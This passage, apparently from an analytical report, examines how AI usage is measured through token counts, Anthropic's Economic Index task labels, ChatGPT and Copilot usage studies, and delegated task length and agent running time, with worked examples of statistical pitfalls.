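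In May 2026 Google also announced a much larger, company-wide total of 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month (cited in Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026, *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*). API customers accounted for 16 to 22 billion tokens a minute at that time, or about 22 to 30 per cent of the total. Most of the rest presumably came from Google's own products, such as Search and the Gemini app. Putting the API figure for autumn 2025 and the company-wide figure for May 2026 in one series would show more than tenfold growth in seven months, when API use actually grew between two- and threefold.

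### What people send through OpenRouter

Google's totals do not show what the tokens were for. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) examines that question using more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to hundreds of models from different developers. The researchers, from OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had the time, model and token counts for billions of requests, but not the text. Most of their analysis covers November 2024 to November 2025.

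OpenRouter ran about 0.25 per cent of requests through a Google text classifier to find out what they were about. Aubakirova and colleagues explain that the sample came only from users who had agreed to share data in return for a discount. The classifier read at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt, or roughly 250 tokens of English. By late 2025 the average prompt was over 6,000 tokens, so the label was often based on a small part of the text.

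The share of tokens going through reasoning models rose from almost nothing in early 2025 to more than half by the end of the study. This figure counts all the tokens those models handled, including input, so it shows which models people used rather than how much reasoning the models did. The share can also rise when a developer replaces an ordinary model with a reasoning one and customers just move to the replacement.

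The average prompt also grew from about 1,500 tokens in early 2024 to more than 6,000, and the average response from about 150 to 400. Input therefore made up about 94 per cent of the total, so a token count mostly measures the text sent to models. The exact levels are uncertain, because Aubakirova and colleagues also report a combined average of just over 5,400 tokens for prompt and response, which is less than their figure for the prompt alone.

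Token volume rises when requests get longer, even if the number of requests stays the same. On these figures, tokens per request grew about 3.9-fold in about 21 months, or a little more than twofold a year. If requests to Google lengthened at the same pace, their number only about doubled over the year to October 2026, while Google's token volume rose roughly 4.5-fold. The number of completed tasks might have risen less, since an agent can make 20 requests to finish one task.

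The study also reports that programming rose from about 11 per cent of tokens in early 2025 to more than 50 per cent by November. The starting figure is doubtful, because OpenRouter began consistent labelling only in May. Borri and colleagues, using the same kind of labels, put programming at 37 per cent in April 2026 and a separate category called technology at 26 per cent. Either programming's share fell over the winter or the two teams calculated it differently.

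Programming's share of tokens is also larger than its share of requests, because programming prompts were three to four times as long as general ones. At that ratio, a category with half the tokens would have only 20 to 25 per cent of the requests. Programming was the main reason the average prompt grew, since prompts in other categories stayed about the same length.

OpenRouter's customers are not typical AI users. Borri and colleagues, whose data run to April 2026, estimate that the platform handles about 2 per cent of the world's tokens and warn that it probably overrepresents developers and sophisticated users. The average account had used more than five models. A bank that buys directly from Anthropic does not appear in the data, nor does a company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines. More than half of the tokens for open-weight models on OpenRouter went to roleplay and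 storytelling, and few offices use AI mainly for those purposes.

A small number of heavy users also dominate the totals. Accounts averaged 1.2 million tokens on days they were active, but the median was 79,000. In May 2025 one large account caused a visible spike in the share of tokens from requests that used tools. Weekly volume on OpenRouter grew about 1,400-fold between January 2024 and April 2026, but much of that must reflect the platform's own rise from a very small base.

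### Agents' share of tokens and of dollars

Borri and colleagues also compared agents' share of tokens with their share of spending. They counted a request as agentic if it ended with the model calling an outside tool. This rough definition includes a single weather lookup but excludes the last step of a long agent run, when the model stops calling tools and gives its answer.

On this definition, agents' share of tokens rose from near zero in 2024 to 52.2 per cent in April 2026. Their share of dollars rose much more slowly. If agents use a share $s$ of all tokens and their average price per token is $r$ times that of other requests, then their share of spending is

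$$d = \frac{rs}{rs + 1 - s}$$

If agents' tokens cost half as much as other tokens (a hypothetical price), 52.2 per cent of tokens would bring in only 35 per cent of the dollars. A fall in price that affected all tokens equally would leave $d$ unchanged, so agents' tokens must have become cheaper relative to the rest.

Borri and colleagues attribute the falling price of agents' tokens to more caching and more use of cheap models. Cached input grew from almost nothing in 2024 to between two-fifths and half of all tokens on the platform, while reasoning tokens grew far more slowly. The bug-fixing agent shows how caching alone can lower the average price. We can therefore reasonably say that agents accounted for about half of the tokens on OpenRouter by April 2026, but not that they accounted for half of what customers were willing to pay for. Even agents' share of spending can understate their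 value, since a cheap token may do useful work.

### How counts rise or fall without a change in demand

AI companies are heavy users of their own models. Pichai described a Google Chrome team that is using AI to rewrite code and expects to finish two years' work in three months. The tokens used this way may be very useful, but no customer decided they were worth the price. They should be included in estimates of how much work AI does, but not of market demand.

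Automatic features add tokens that nobody asked for. If Google Search wrote AI summaries for twice as many queries, Google's token count would rise even if most people scrolled past them. Excluding Google's own products does not entirely solve this, because its customers can build automatic features too. An email company might pay Google to summarise every incoming message, including the ones its users delete unread.

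Free offers have a similar effect. xAI's models were free on OpenRouter for a time and attracted substantial use, so Aubakirova and colleagues left the company out of their comparison of programming providers. Use of a free model is weak evidence that people would have paid for it.

Employers can also inflate the count. A manager who ranks staff by tokens used gives them a reason to run agents on pointless jobs, or to send an entire codebase when one file would do. These tokens are hard to filter out, because the employer pays for them like any others. Some developers publish their usage on the leaderboard of Tokscale, a tool that tracks coding assistants. Wong and colleagues took their data from this leaderboard, and people who volunteer for it probably use more tokens than most.

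Better models can instead reduce the token count. If a new model finds the bug in 8 steps instead of 20, the agent uses 140,000 tokens instead of 590,000, a drop of 76 per cent. Total token volume would then fall unless customers gave the agent more than four times as many bugs to fix. Token volume can therefore stay flat despite a large gain in capability, or rise steeply with no gain.

### Choosing a count

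Paid tokens are the best count for questions about demand, such as whether customers buy more after a new model comes out. They exclude free offers and a company's use of its own models, and they match the quantity in the revenue identity. Few sellers publish them. Pichai spoke of growth in "paid token usage" but gave only thresholds. Nearly 500 cloud customers had each processed more than 1 trillion tokens in the past year, and more than 2,000 enterprises had passed 100 billion. These figures show that heavy use extends beyond a few companies, but they can't be converted into a total. An analyst with billing data should also count cached and new input separately, so that a change in software design isn't mistaken for a surge in demand.

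Output tokens are better for estimating how much text and code the models produce. Counting only output removes the effect of rereading, so the agent in the example looks 10 times as active as the single request instead of 66 times. Output tokens are a poor measure of work that is mostly reading, such as checking a long contract for one missing clause. Reasoning can also inflate them, since a model may write thousands of tokens before a one-line answer. Where a provider reports reasoning tokens separately, it helps to count output with and without them.

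Tokens per completed task is useful for measuring efficiency, such as whether a new model needs less text to do the same job. The calculation should include tokens used in failed attempts. Suppose the agent fixes nine bugs in ten and the single-request product only three in ten, and failed attempts use as many tokens as successful ones. The agent then needs about 656,000 tokens per fixed bug and the other product 30,000, so the gap narrows from 66-fold to 22-fold.

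The difficulty is counting the completed tasks. Even the efficiency index by Wong and colleagues does not measure what organisations accomplish. It scores them on how well they reuse cached text and how rarely they choose expensive models. The bug-fixing agent would score 92 per cent on cache hit rate and the single request zero, although the agent costs 12 times as much for the same fix.

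## Reading usage records task by task

Token counts don't show what users were trying to get done, but usage records partly do. Anthropic has published one series of these records, the Anthropic Economic Index, since early 2025. Each edition sorts a large sample of conversations with Claude into the kinds of work that people do in their jobs. But nearly every figure in the series is a share, so coding's share of conversations can fall even in a month when people write more code with Claude than ever before.

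### From a conversation to an occupational task

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system Anthropic's researchers use to sort and count conversations without reading them. A Claude model answers a set question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done, with instructions to leave out private details. The system then groups similar answers, drops any group that comes from too few accounts, and has a model write a title for each remaining group. A final check deletes groups whose descriptions still reveal private information. Sorting 100,000 conversations this way cost about 49 dollars.

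Anthropic needed categories for its Economic Index that stay the same from one sample to the next, so it used the task list in O*NET, a US Department of Labor database. O*NET describes each occupation by the tasks its workers perform, such as modifying existing software to correct errors, and lists nearly 20,000 tasks. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) matched a million conversations from one week in December 2024 to these tasks. The conversations came from the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website, and the sample excluded business customers.

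To match conversations to tasks, the researchers first had a small model judge whether each conversation possibly involved an occupational task, and they set aside those that didn't. The full task list was too long to fit into one request, so they arranged it as a tree with 12 broad groups, 474 narrower ones and 19,530 individual tasks. Claude chose a broad group, then a narrower one inside it, then a single task. The researchers discarded tasks with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five accounts, which protects privacy and reduces noise. When several occupations shared a task, the researchers split its conversations equally among them, so 300 conversations on a task shared by three occupations added 100 to each.

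Claude also labelled each conversation by how the user worked with it:

| Label | What the user does | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Hands over a task with little back-and-forth | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Reports results, such as error messages, until the task is done | Automation |
| Task iteration | Refines a piece of work together with Claude | Collaboration |
| Learning | Asks for information or an explanation | Collaboration |
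| Validation | Asks Claude to check the user's own work | Collaboration |

Anthropic calls collaboration "augmentation". Automation here means only that the user left the work to Claude. A request to translate one paragraph into French counts as automation, although Claude has almost nothing to decide.

### How accurate the labels are

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew. Clio put 94 per cent in the right category, against 5 per cent for random guessing. Real conversations are probably harder to sort. Handa and colleagues checked 150 real conversations by hand and found an acceptable match for 95 per cent at the top level of the task tree and 86 per cent at the level of single tasks. They agreed with the collaboration label in 91 per cent of cases. Because the sample was small, the 86 per cent figure could be off by about six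 points either way. All 150 conversations came from users who had chosen to send feedback.

Errors of this size matter little for large categories but can badly distort the measured share of rare ones. Suppose a task makes up 0.1 per cent of conversations, and the model wrongly adds 0.1 per cent of all the others to it. The task's measured share nearly doubles. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) found in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that tasks involving internet and library research rose from 0.003 to 0.27 per cent of conversations between March and August 2025. An increase is credible, since Anthropic had launched a research feature in April, but the 90-fold multiple is too sensitive to classification errors to be worth quoting.

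Sampling error hardly matters, because in a random sample of a million conversations, a share of 24 per cent is accurate to within about a tenth of a point. When a share moves by several points, the analyst should check who was using the product that week and whether Anthropic had changed its labelling.

A task label does not identify the user's job, so someone planning their own meals adds to the count for dietitians. Anthropic also cannot see what happens to the output. A user who pastes Claude's draft into a document and rewrites it for an hour looks the same as one who sends it unchanged, so the automation share may be too high. Abuse can also distort the figures. Utah had almost the highest use per person in the United States in August 2025, but Appel and colleagues found that a notable fraction of it might have come from coordinated abuse, with an unusually high share of directive conversations.

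### What changed between January 2025 and February 2026

The series continued with *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026), which analysed a week in November 2025, and *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), which analysed a week in February 2026. From August 2025, the Index also covered API traffic.

| Sample | Ten commonest tasks, Claude.ai | Computer and mathematical tasks, Claude.ai | Automation, Claude.ai | Ten commonest tasks, API |
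|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 21% | 37% | 41% | not sampled |
| August 2025 | 23% | 37% | 49% | 28% |
| November 2025 | 24% | 34% | 45% | 32% |
| February 2026 | 19% | 35% | slightly changed | 33% |

The rise in automation up to August may partly reflect better models, but some of it came from a change in how conversations were labelled. Directive conversations went from 27 to 39 per cent, and Appel and colleagues suggested that Claude was getting more things right at the first attempt, or that users had learned to trust it with whole tasks. Automation rose across many occupations, so a change in the mix of tasks does not explain the increase. Anthropic had also switched to a newer Claude model for the labelling, and when the researchers relabelled the August conversations with the older model, automation came to 45 per cent instead of 49.

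By November automation had fallen back by four points, but Anthropic had changed the labelling model again. An earlier change of model had produced a gap of the same size on identical data, so the apparent reversal may come from the labelling. The share of directive conversations fell by seven points, which is harder to explain by labelling alone. Anthropic thinks new features such as file creation and memory may have encouraged people to work with Claude step by step.

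API traffic is much more automated, at 77 per cent in August 2025 and about three-quarters in November, because a company's program usually sends a request and accepts the reply. In February Anthropic reported a sharp fall in this share too. The fall is hard to interpret because each API record was a single prompt and reply, sometimes taken from the middle of a longer session.

Another measure is how widely Claude is used within occupations. In the first sample, Claude was used for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 36 per cent of occupations. By November 2025 the figure was 49 per cent, and it barely changed in February. The later figures pool all the samples so far, so they can never fall, and each new sample gives a rare task another chance to pass the 15-conversation threshold. Some of the increase from 36 to 49 per cent would have happened even if people had kept using Claude in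 the same way.

The biggest change in February was that the ten most common tasks fell from 24 to 19 per cent of Claude.ai traffic. Anthropic gives several reasons. Programmers were moving from Claude.ai to Claude Code, a coding agent whose traffic goes through the API. Coursework fell from 19 to 12 per cent of conversations, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. A wave of new sign-ups brought in casual users, and personal conversations rose from 35 to 42 per cent.

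The published figures support the first reason only weakly. Computer and mathematical tasks made up 34 per cent of Claude.ai conversations in November and 35 per cent in February. Anthropic also reports that their share had fallen by 18 per cent since August, which would put it at about 30 per cent. The January report gives both 34 and 36 per cent for November. Anthropic may have counted unclassified conversations in some of these figures and left them out of others. Whatever the cause, a change of one or two points in this series means very little.

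The student holiday is easier to allow for, by leaving out coursework. Without it, personal use was 35 of the remaining 81 percentage points in November (43 per cent) and 42 of the remaining 88 in February (48 per cent). Personal use still gained on work, but its share rose by less than five points instead of seven.

### The redesign for long agent sessions

By 2026 a single exchange was a poor unit for counting work. Each step of a Claude Code job was a separate API call, and Anthropic's method labelled the calls as distinct tasks. Coding could therefore spread across many task categories just because an agent had divided up the job. This is one reason the ten most common API tasks kept about the same share in February despite an influx of coding.

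In its June 2026 report, Anthropic began sampling conversations continuously instead of for one week at a time. A new classifier sorts what each conversation produced into more than 30 categories, such as documents, apps and explanations. Anthropic also now reports results by month, with one set for the API and one for chat combined with Cowork, another of its agent products.

Continuous sampling shows how much earlier results could have depended on which week was sampled. Personal use rises from around 35 per cent of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under 50 per cent at weekends. If people used the products on a public holiday as they do on a Sunday, one weekday holiday would raise that week's personal share by about two points. Tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, just before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May.

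The record of outputs lets analysts compare sessions that produced the same kind of thing. Anthropic rates how much Claude decides for itself on a scale from 1 to 5, and Claude Code sessions score 0.37 points higher on average than chat and Cowork conversations. About a third of the gap arises because people make different things in Claude Code, but the other two-thirds remains when the output is the same. For example, a typical chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while a typical Claude Code session that produces one contains a single human prompt.

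Stronger models are not the main reason for the gap. Claude Code sessions use Opus, Anthropic's most capable class of model in this comparison, far more often, but the gap was still 0.26 points among conversations that all ran on the mid-range Sonnet. Delegation across Anthropic's products could therefore increase a good deal as people move from chat to Claude Code, even if nobody releases a better model.

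What a conversation produces also helps explain its token count. Among work conversations, building an app takes more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, and a typical explanation takes about a fifth as many. Higher-paid work tends to use more tokens, but there are large exceptions. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, yet conversations about pharmacists' tasks use about a twentieth as many tokens.

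The redesign makes comparisons with earlier reports difficult. The weekday and weekend figures imply that personal use was at most about 39 per cent over a whole week, compared with 42 per cent in February. This difference does not establish a fall in personal use, because the new figure includes Cowork, which people may use more for their jobs.

### An average that fell while the models improved

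Anthropic estimates the value of the tasks people bring to Claude from the average hourly wage of the American workers who perform them. On Claude.ai, this average fell from $49.3 in November 2025 to $47.9 in February 2026. But Anthropic released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 between the start of the first sample and the end of the second, and the longest time horizon METR had measured more than doubled over the same winter. The fall in the average is therefore weak evidence that Claude became slightly less useful for skilled work.

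The average cannot measure the quality of the models, because of how Anthropic calculates it. Let $s_k$ be the share of conversations on task $k$ in the first sample, $s'_k$ the share in the second, and $w_k$ the wage attached to the task. If the wage table stays the same, the change in the average is

$$\Delta \bar{w} = \sum_k (s'_k - s_k)\, w_k$$

The average changes only when tasks' shares of usage change. A better model can raise it by attracting more highly paid work, but not by doing the same work better. The average may fall if the model also attracts people who want a recipe or a football score.

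An invented example shows how this can happen while every kind of use grows. Suppose Claude.ai handled a million conversations in one week of November and 1.5 million in one week of February:

| Kind of task | Hourly wage | November | February | Growth | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 60 dollars | 350,000 | 480,000 | 37% | 35% to 32% |
| Other professional work | 50 dollars | 400,000 | 555,000 | 39% | 40% to 37% |
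| Everyday questions | 33 dollars | 250,000 | 465,000 | 86% | 25% to 31% |
| All conversations | average 49.3, then 47.9 dollars | 1,000,000 | 1,500,000 | 50% | |

The average falls by as much as Anthropic's did, although coding and other professional work both grew by more than a third in three months. Their shares fell only because everyday questions grew faster. This is a composition effect, a change in an average caused by a change in who or what is counted.

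If coding requests through the API had also grown, from 400,000 to 900,000, coding across both products would have risen by 84 per cent, even though its share of Claude.ai usage shrank. Growth of this kind cannot be measured from the real Index, because each of Anthropic's samples contained a million records regardless of total traffic.

Anthropic attributes the actual fall mostly to more simple factual questions and to coding's move to the API. The evidence for the first cause is stronger. Among newcomers, 44 per cent of conversations were personal, compared with 38 per cent among people who had joined a year earlier. The tasks whose users were newest included writing haikus and checking sports scores, while the longest-standing users were more likely to ask about AI research or managing code. Appel and colleagues found a similar contrast between countries. Coding made up more than half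 of Claude use in India, where use per person was low, but about a third worldwide.

An analyst with access to account data could remove much of this effect by following the same users from one sample to the next. Outsiders can at least hold the task mix fixed by calculating a measure such as the automation share separately for each task, then averaging the results using the first sample's task shares in both periods. This method does not work for the wage measure, which would be the same in both periods. It also misses changes within a task, such as longer coding jobs under the same O*NET label.

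### ChatGPT and Copilot

Coding accounts for a much smaller share of use in OpenAI's records. Gizmodo reports that a 2025 OpenAI study found that only 4.2 per cent of ChatGPT messages were about programming, and that writing was the most common use at work. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* calls coding a niche activity.

OpenAI's figures differ from those for Claude partly because OpenAI counts messages, while Anthropic counts conversations that have passed a filter for occupational tasks. ChatGPT and Claude also have different users. OpenAI notes that its published figures on consumer use leave out business accounts and Codex, its coding agent, so many programmers do not appear in them.

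The companies do not classify conversations the same way either. According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, 49 per cent of messages asked for information or advice, 40 per cent asked ChatGPT to do something, and 11 per cent expressed a view or feeling. The 40 per cent is not equivalent to Anthropic's similar figure of 45 per cent for automation, because the categories differ. If someone asks for an email and then revises it with the model five times, OpenAI's scheme counts this as asking the model to do something, while Anthropic's counts it as collaboration.

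Trends are easier to compare than levels. About 47 per cent of ChatGPT messages were work-related in June 2024, and the share then fell. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that growth was spreading across age groups and countries.

Microsoft saw a similar shift in a sample of 37.5 million consumer Copilot conversations, described in its *It's About Time* (2025). Programming was a leading topic at the start of 2025, but society, culture and history had overtaken it by the end of the year, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft AI Releases Its First-Ever Copilot Usage Study*. GeekWire reports that the researchers attributed the change to Copilot spreading beyond early technical users. The study left out business and education accounts.

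The three companies agree that everyday uses gain share as a consumer chatbot reaches more people, but they agree less about which uses grow fastest. On Claude.ai, tasks from education and library work rose from 9 per cent in January 2025 to 15 per cent in November. On ChatGPT, the fastest growth has been in multimedia, which reached 7.8 per cent of messages according to OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*. Claude.ai returned only text when Anthropic began its series, so it would have missed most demand for multimedia.

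Office products have a different mix of uses. Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) examined more than 100,000 chats with Microsoft 365 Copilot, which is built into programs such as Word. It found that 49 per cent supported cognitive work such as analysis and problem-solving, 19 per cent working with people, 17 per cent producing work and 15 per cent finding information. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2026) matched 200,000 conversations with an earlier public Copilot to work activities and then to occupations, much as Anthropic did. According to Microsoft's *New Future of Work*, the results showed that Copilot was highly applicable to information work in sales, media, technology and administration. Both studies are snapshots, so they don't show which uses are growing.

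### Did use grow where scores rose?

If benchmark gains are real, AI use should grow most in the fields where scores have risen most. Coding is the obvious case to test because its scores have climbed steeply.

The Claude.ai data alone seem to contradict the prediction, since computer and mathematical tasks fell from 40 per cent of conversations in March 2025 to 34 per cent in November. In the API, however, their share rose from 44 per cent in August to 46 per cent in November, and Anthropic's figures imply about 50 per cent by February. The combined trend depends on each product's share of total traffic, which the Index does not give. If the API's share grew from half to 70 per cent between August and February, coding's overall share would have risen from about 40 to 46 per cent. That would fit the prediction, as does programming's growing share of tokens on OpenRouter in 2025, but agents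 that split one job into many requests inflate both figures.

Some of the reported rise in new code may come from a change in labelling. Appel and colleagues report that tasks involving new code rose from 4.1 to 8.6 per cent of conversations between early 2025 and August, while fixing errors fell from 16.1 to 13.3 per cent. They suggest that more reliable models left users with less to fix. But about three-quarters of the rise comes from a single O*NET task, "write new programs or modify existing programs", which covers old code as well as new. Another task with similar wording lost more than half its share. Anthropic had changed the labelling model between the samples, so some conversations may have moved from one near-identical label to another.

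Comparing two models available at the same time avoids some of these problems. Handa and colleagues compared what people used Claude 3 Opus and the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet for over the same three weeks. People used Sonnet, which did well on outside coding tests, relatively more for programming, and Opus relatively more for creative writing and education. New users or a student holiday would have affected both models, so they are unlikely to explain the difference. People may still have chosen a model by its reputation, which rested partly on benchmark scores, rather than because they noticed a difference in their own work.

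API customers have a stronger reason to notice, because they pay more per token for Opus than for Anthropic's other models. In February 2026, the share of API traffic using Opus was 2.8 percentage points higher for every extra $10 in a task's hourly wage, compared with 1.5 points on Claude.ai. Customers evidently thought the stronger model was worth more for some tasks than for others. This makes it more likely that the gains are real, but it doesn't show that use grew fastest where scores rose fastest.

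Outside coding, usage records provide little evidence about capability trends. O*NET puts mathematics in the same broad group as computing, so the published shares don't show whether use for mathematics grew along with the large gains on mathematics tests. Science tasks rose from 6 to 7 per cent of Claude.ai conversations between January and August 2025, but their share had fallen by November. Education's share grew much more, but student use varies with the school year. Some of the fastest growth had little to do with test scores. Searching databases and other sources rose from 0.03 to 0.49 per cent of conversations after Anthropic added web search to Claude.ai.

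Low use also does not show that a model lacks the ability. Anthropic finds that language models could theoretically perform many more tasks than it sees people doing with Claude. In the first sample, use in healthcare was lower than earlier forecasts suggested. Handa and colleagues mention regulation and access to sensitive information as possible barriers in highly specialised jobs.

A proper test would compare growth in the number of tasks in each field with the rise in scores on benchmarks where models can still improve. It would count tasks for the same users over time and across all of a company's products. Even then, there might be only a dozen fields to compare. Coding could be so far ahead on both measures that it produced the whole correlation, so the analyst should repeat the calculation without it.

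## Measuring whether people hand over longer and harder work

A task label does not show how big a job is. Fixing one line of a program and spending a week restructuring it can both be labeled "modifying software." To find out whether people give AI systems bigger jobs as benchmark scores rise, an analyst needs to know the delegated task length, which is the time a skilled person would need to do the work a user hands over. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes successfully half the time, is also measured in human working time, so delegated task length is the usage measure closest to a benchmark.

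### Estimating length, difficulty and autonomy

Users of AI rarely record how long a job would have taken them without it. For the January 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic therefore had Claude read conversations from November 2025 and estimate how long a competent professional would have needed without AI. The estimates averaged 3.1 hours on Claude.ai and 1.7 hours for API traffic. On Claude.ai, software requests averaged 3.3 hours and everyday personal tasks averaged 1.8 hours.

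Anthropic found earlier that Claude's time estimates correlate with the actual time people spend on software engineering tasks, but it claims only that the new measures are directionally accurate. A job that Claude puts at four hours is probably longer than one it puts at one hour, though it may not take four. If Claude always estimates twice the true time, the growth rate is still correct. Switching to a newer version of Claude to make the estimates can create a false trend, as it partly did with the automation share.

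To measure difficulty, Claude estimated how many years of schooling a person would need to understand the user's prompt. Software requests came to about 13.8 years and personal tasks to just over 9. Across occupations, the estimates match how many workers hold a degree. But schooling measures how hard a request is to read, and a one-line question about why a factory's output fell can be easy to read and very hard to answer. Schooling also predicts failure only weakly, as Claude.ai succeeded on 70 per cent of tasks needing less than a high-school education and 66 per cent of college-level ones. As another indicator of difficulty, Claude judged whether users could have done the job themselves, and thought they could for 96 per cent of the personal requests and 82 per cent of the software requests.

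Analysts have several measures of how much users leave to the AI, and each can change without any improvement in the models:

| Measure | How an analyst gets it | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy rating | A model scores how much the AI decided for itself | A new version of the scoring model |
| Uninterrupted running time | Logs of when an agent starts and stops | Faster models; several agents sharing a job |
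| Actions in a row | A count of tool calls between human messages | Smaller steps |
| Interruptions | Logs of users stepping in | More experienced users; harder tasks |
| Advance approval | Logs of sessions in which the agent needs no permission for each action | Default settings |

Action counts have grown quickly at Anthropic. In August 2025 the company surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and studied their use of Claude Code (Anthropic, 2025). A web summary of that study, *How AI is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, reports that Claude was taking more than 21 actions in a row without human input, compared with 10 six months earlier. The jobs may not have doubled in size, since one action can be anything from reading a single file to running an hour-long test.

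### Success against task length

For the January report, Anthropic also had Claude judge whether each task succeeded, then plotted the success rate against estimated human time and fitted a straight line for each product. In API traffic, success fell from around 60 per cent on tasks under an hour to roughly 45 per cent on tasks over five hours, and the line crossed 50 per cent at 3.5 hours. On Claude.ai, success fell much more slowly, and Anthropic had to extend the line to about 19 hours before it reached 50 per cent.

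| Source | Length at which success falls to half |
|---|---|
| METR, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 hours |
| Claude API traffic, November 2025 | 3.5 hours |
| METR, Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours |
| Claude.ai, November 2025 | about 19 hours (extrapolated) |

Sonnet 4.5 is the right comparison, because Anthropic collected the data just before it released Opus 4.5. The API figure is nearly twice METR's figure for Sonnet 4.5, and the Claude.ai figure is more than nine times METR's.

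The API figure depends heavily on how Anthropic fitted the line. Each data point is an O*NET task, with its average length and average success rate, so a rare task apparently counts as much as a common one. METR fits its curve to individual tasks. A straight line fitted to individual API records would pass through their averages, which were 1.7 hours and 49 per cent. As long as it sloped downwards, it would cross 50 per cent at a little under 1.7 hours, half the published figure and slightly below METR's. The most common API jobs evidently fail more often than other jobs of the same length. Many of them are coding jobs, and software requests also succeeded less often than average on Claude.ai, at 61 per cent compared with 67.

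Small errors in judging success also move the crossing point a long way, because the lines are so flat. The API line falls by about 3 percentage points per hour of task length, so if Claude marks 5 per cent of tasks as successes when they failed, the crossing point moves by more than an hour and a half. The Claude.ai line seems to fall by only about one point per hour, so the same error would move its crossing point by about five hours. Errors of this size are likely because Claude judges from the transcript alone.

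Users also help the model in ways METR's tests do not allow. Suppose a ten-hour job has five two-hour parts, and the model succeeds at 60 per cent of such parts. Its chance of getting all five right unaided is only 8 per cent. If the user checks each part and asks for a second attempt when the first fails, the chance rises to 42 per cent. If the user keeps asking until each part succeeds, the job always gets done. Claude.ai's 19-hour figure therefore reflects a person and a model working together. An API record is a single prompt and reply, so it contains no such corrections, which probably explains much of the gap between the two products.

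### Users choose what to hand over

METR gives every model the same tasks, whereas users give Claude the tasks they expect it to complete. This selection can raise the measured success rate well above what the model would achieve on all work of that length. It can also hide progress. Suppose engineers have 100 four-hour jobs a month, of which 40 are clearly specified and 60 are messy. The older model succeeds on 80 per cent of the clear jobs and 20 per cent of the messy ones, so the engineers hand over 36 clear jobs and only 12 messy ones. A better model succeeds on 90 and 40 per cent, and they now hand over all 40 clear jobs and 42 messy ones. The measured success rate falls slightly, from 65 to 64 per cent, even though the new model is better at both kinds of job.

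| | Older model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate if the engineers handed over everything | 44% | 60% |
| Jobs they hand over | 48 | 82 |
| Success rate on those jobs | 65% | 64% |
| Jobs the model completes | 31 | 53 |

The model has improved a lot, but the success rate in the usage records has fallen slightly because the engineers responded by giving it harder work. Anthropic likewise warns that its own curve might not rise when models improve. The number of jobs completed at each length is more informative than the success rate, as long as the analyst also knows how many jobs of each length there were to do.

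API customers choose tasks they can automate, while people on Claude.ai choose tasks that benefit from going back and forth. Users of either product may never give the model a half-hour task that takes twenty minutes to describe, even if the model would do it perfectly. The API figure is within a factor of two of METR's, but this supports METR's result only mildly, because so many of these differences could have cancelled out.

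### Longer runs, without jumps at model releases

Running time can be measured without asking a model to estimate anything. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user, and called each such stretch a turn. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds over several months, but the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

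Running time rose smoothly. If it depended only on what the models could do, it should have jumped with each model Anthropic released during the period, including Opus 4.5, which You and Bye connect with the surge in revenue from coding agents. Anthropic suggests that experienced users came to trust the tool and gave it more ambitious work, and that the product improved. It concludes that existing models could already work more independently than people let them.

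That conclusion seems right, but the smooth curve is only moderate evidence for it. People don't all switch to a new model when it comes out, and those who do need time to discover what it can handle. A large gain in capability could therefore produce a gradual rise in running time. The curve is evidence against running time following capability immediately.

Anthropic's data on Claude Code offers more direct evidence that experience matters. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving each action in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users, because they had stopped checking every step and watched for trouble. An analyst who took interruptions as a sign of distrust would wrongly conclude that trust falls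 with experience.

Some of this difference may come from which users stay. The approval data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. They may have been more willing to delegate from the start. To separate the two explanations, Anthropic would need to compare these users' later sessions with their own first 50.

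After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter, but a change in capability is unlikely to be the reason. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February. If the newcomers ran as many turns as the existing users but no long ones, the longest 0.1 per cent of all turns would be the longest 0.2 per cent of the existing users' turns, and the measured length would drop even if nobody changed their habits. Anthropic also suggests that people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reads the same chart as showing a rebound when Opus 4.6 came out, which would be slight evidence of a release effect.

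Anthropic compares its figure of about 42 minutes for the longest Claude Code turns with METR's horizon of nearly five hours for Opus 4.5, but warns that the two are not directly comparable, because the 42 minutes is the time Claude worked, not the time a person would need. On Claude.ai, tasks that would take a person 3.1 hours alone took about 15 minutes with Claude, which is about twelve times faster. If Claude Code saved time at the same rate, a 42-minute turn would do work that takes a person nearly nine hours. This conversion is very rough, but it means the gap between 42 minutes and five hours is not good evidence that users hold the models back.

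Running time is more useful alongside a measure of results. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks set by Anthropic's own staff doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Less careful supervision alone could explain the drop in interventions, but it should not have raised the success rate. However, Claude judged both the difficulty of the tasks and whether they succeeded.

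### Records from inside two AI companies

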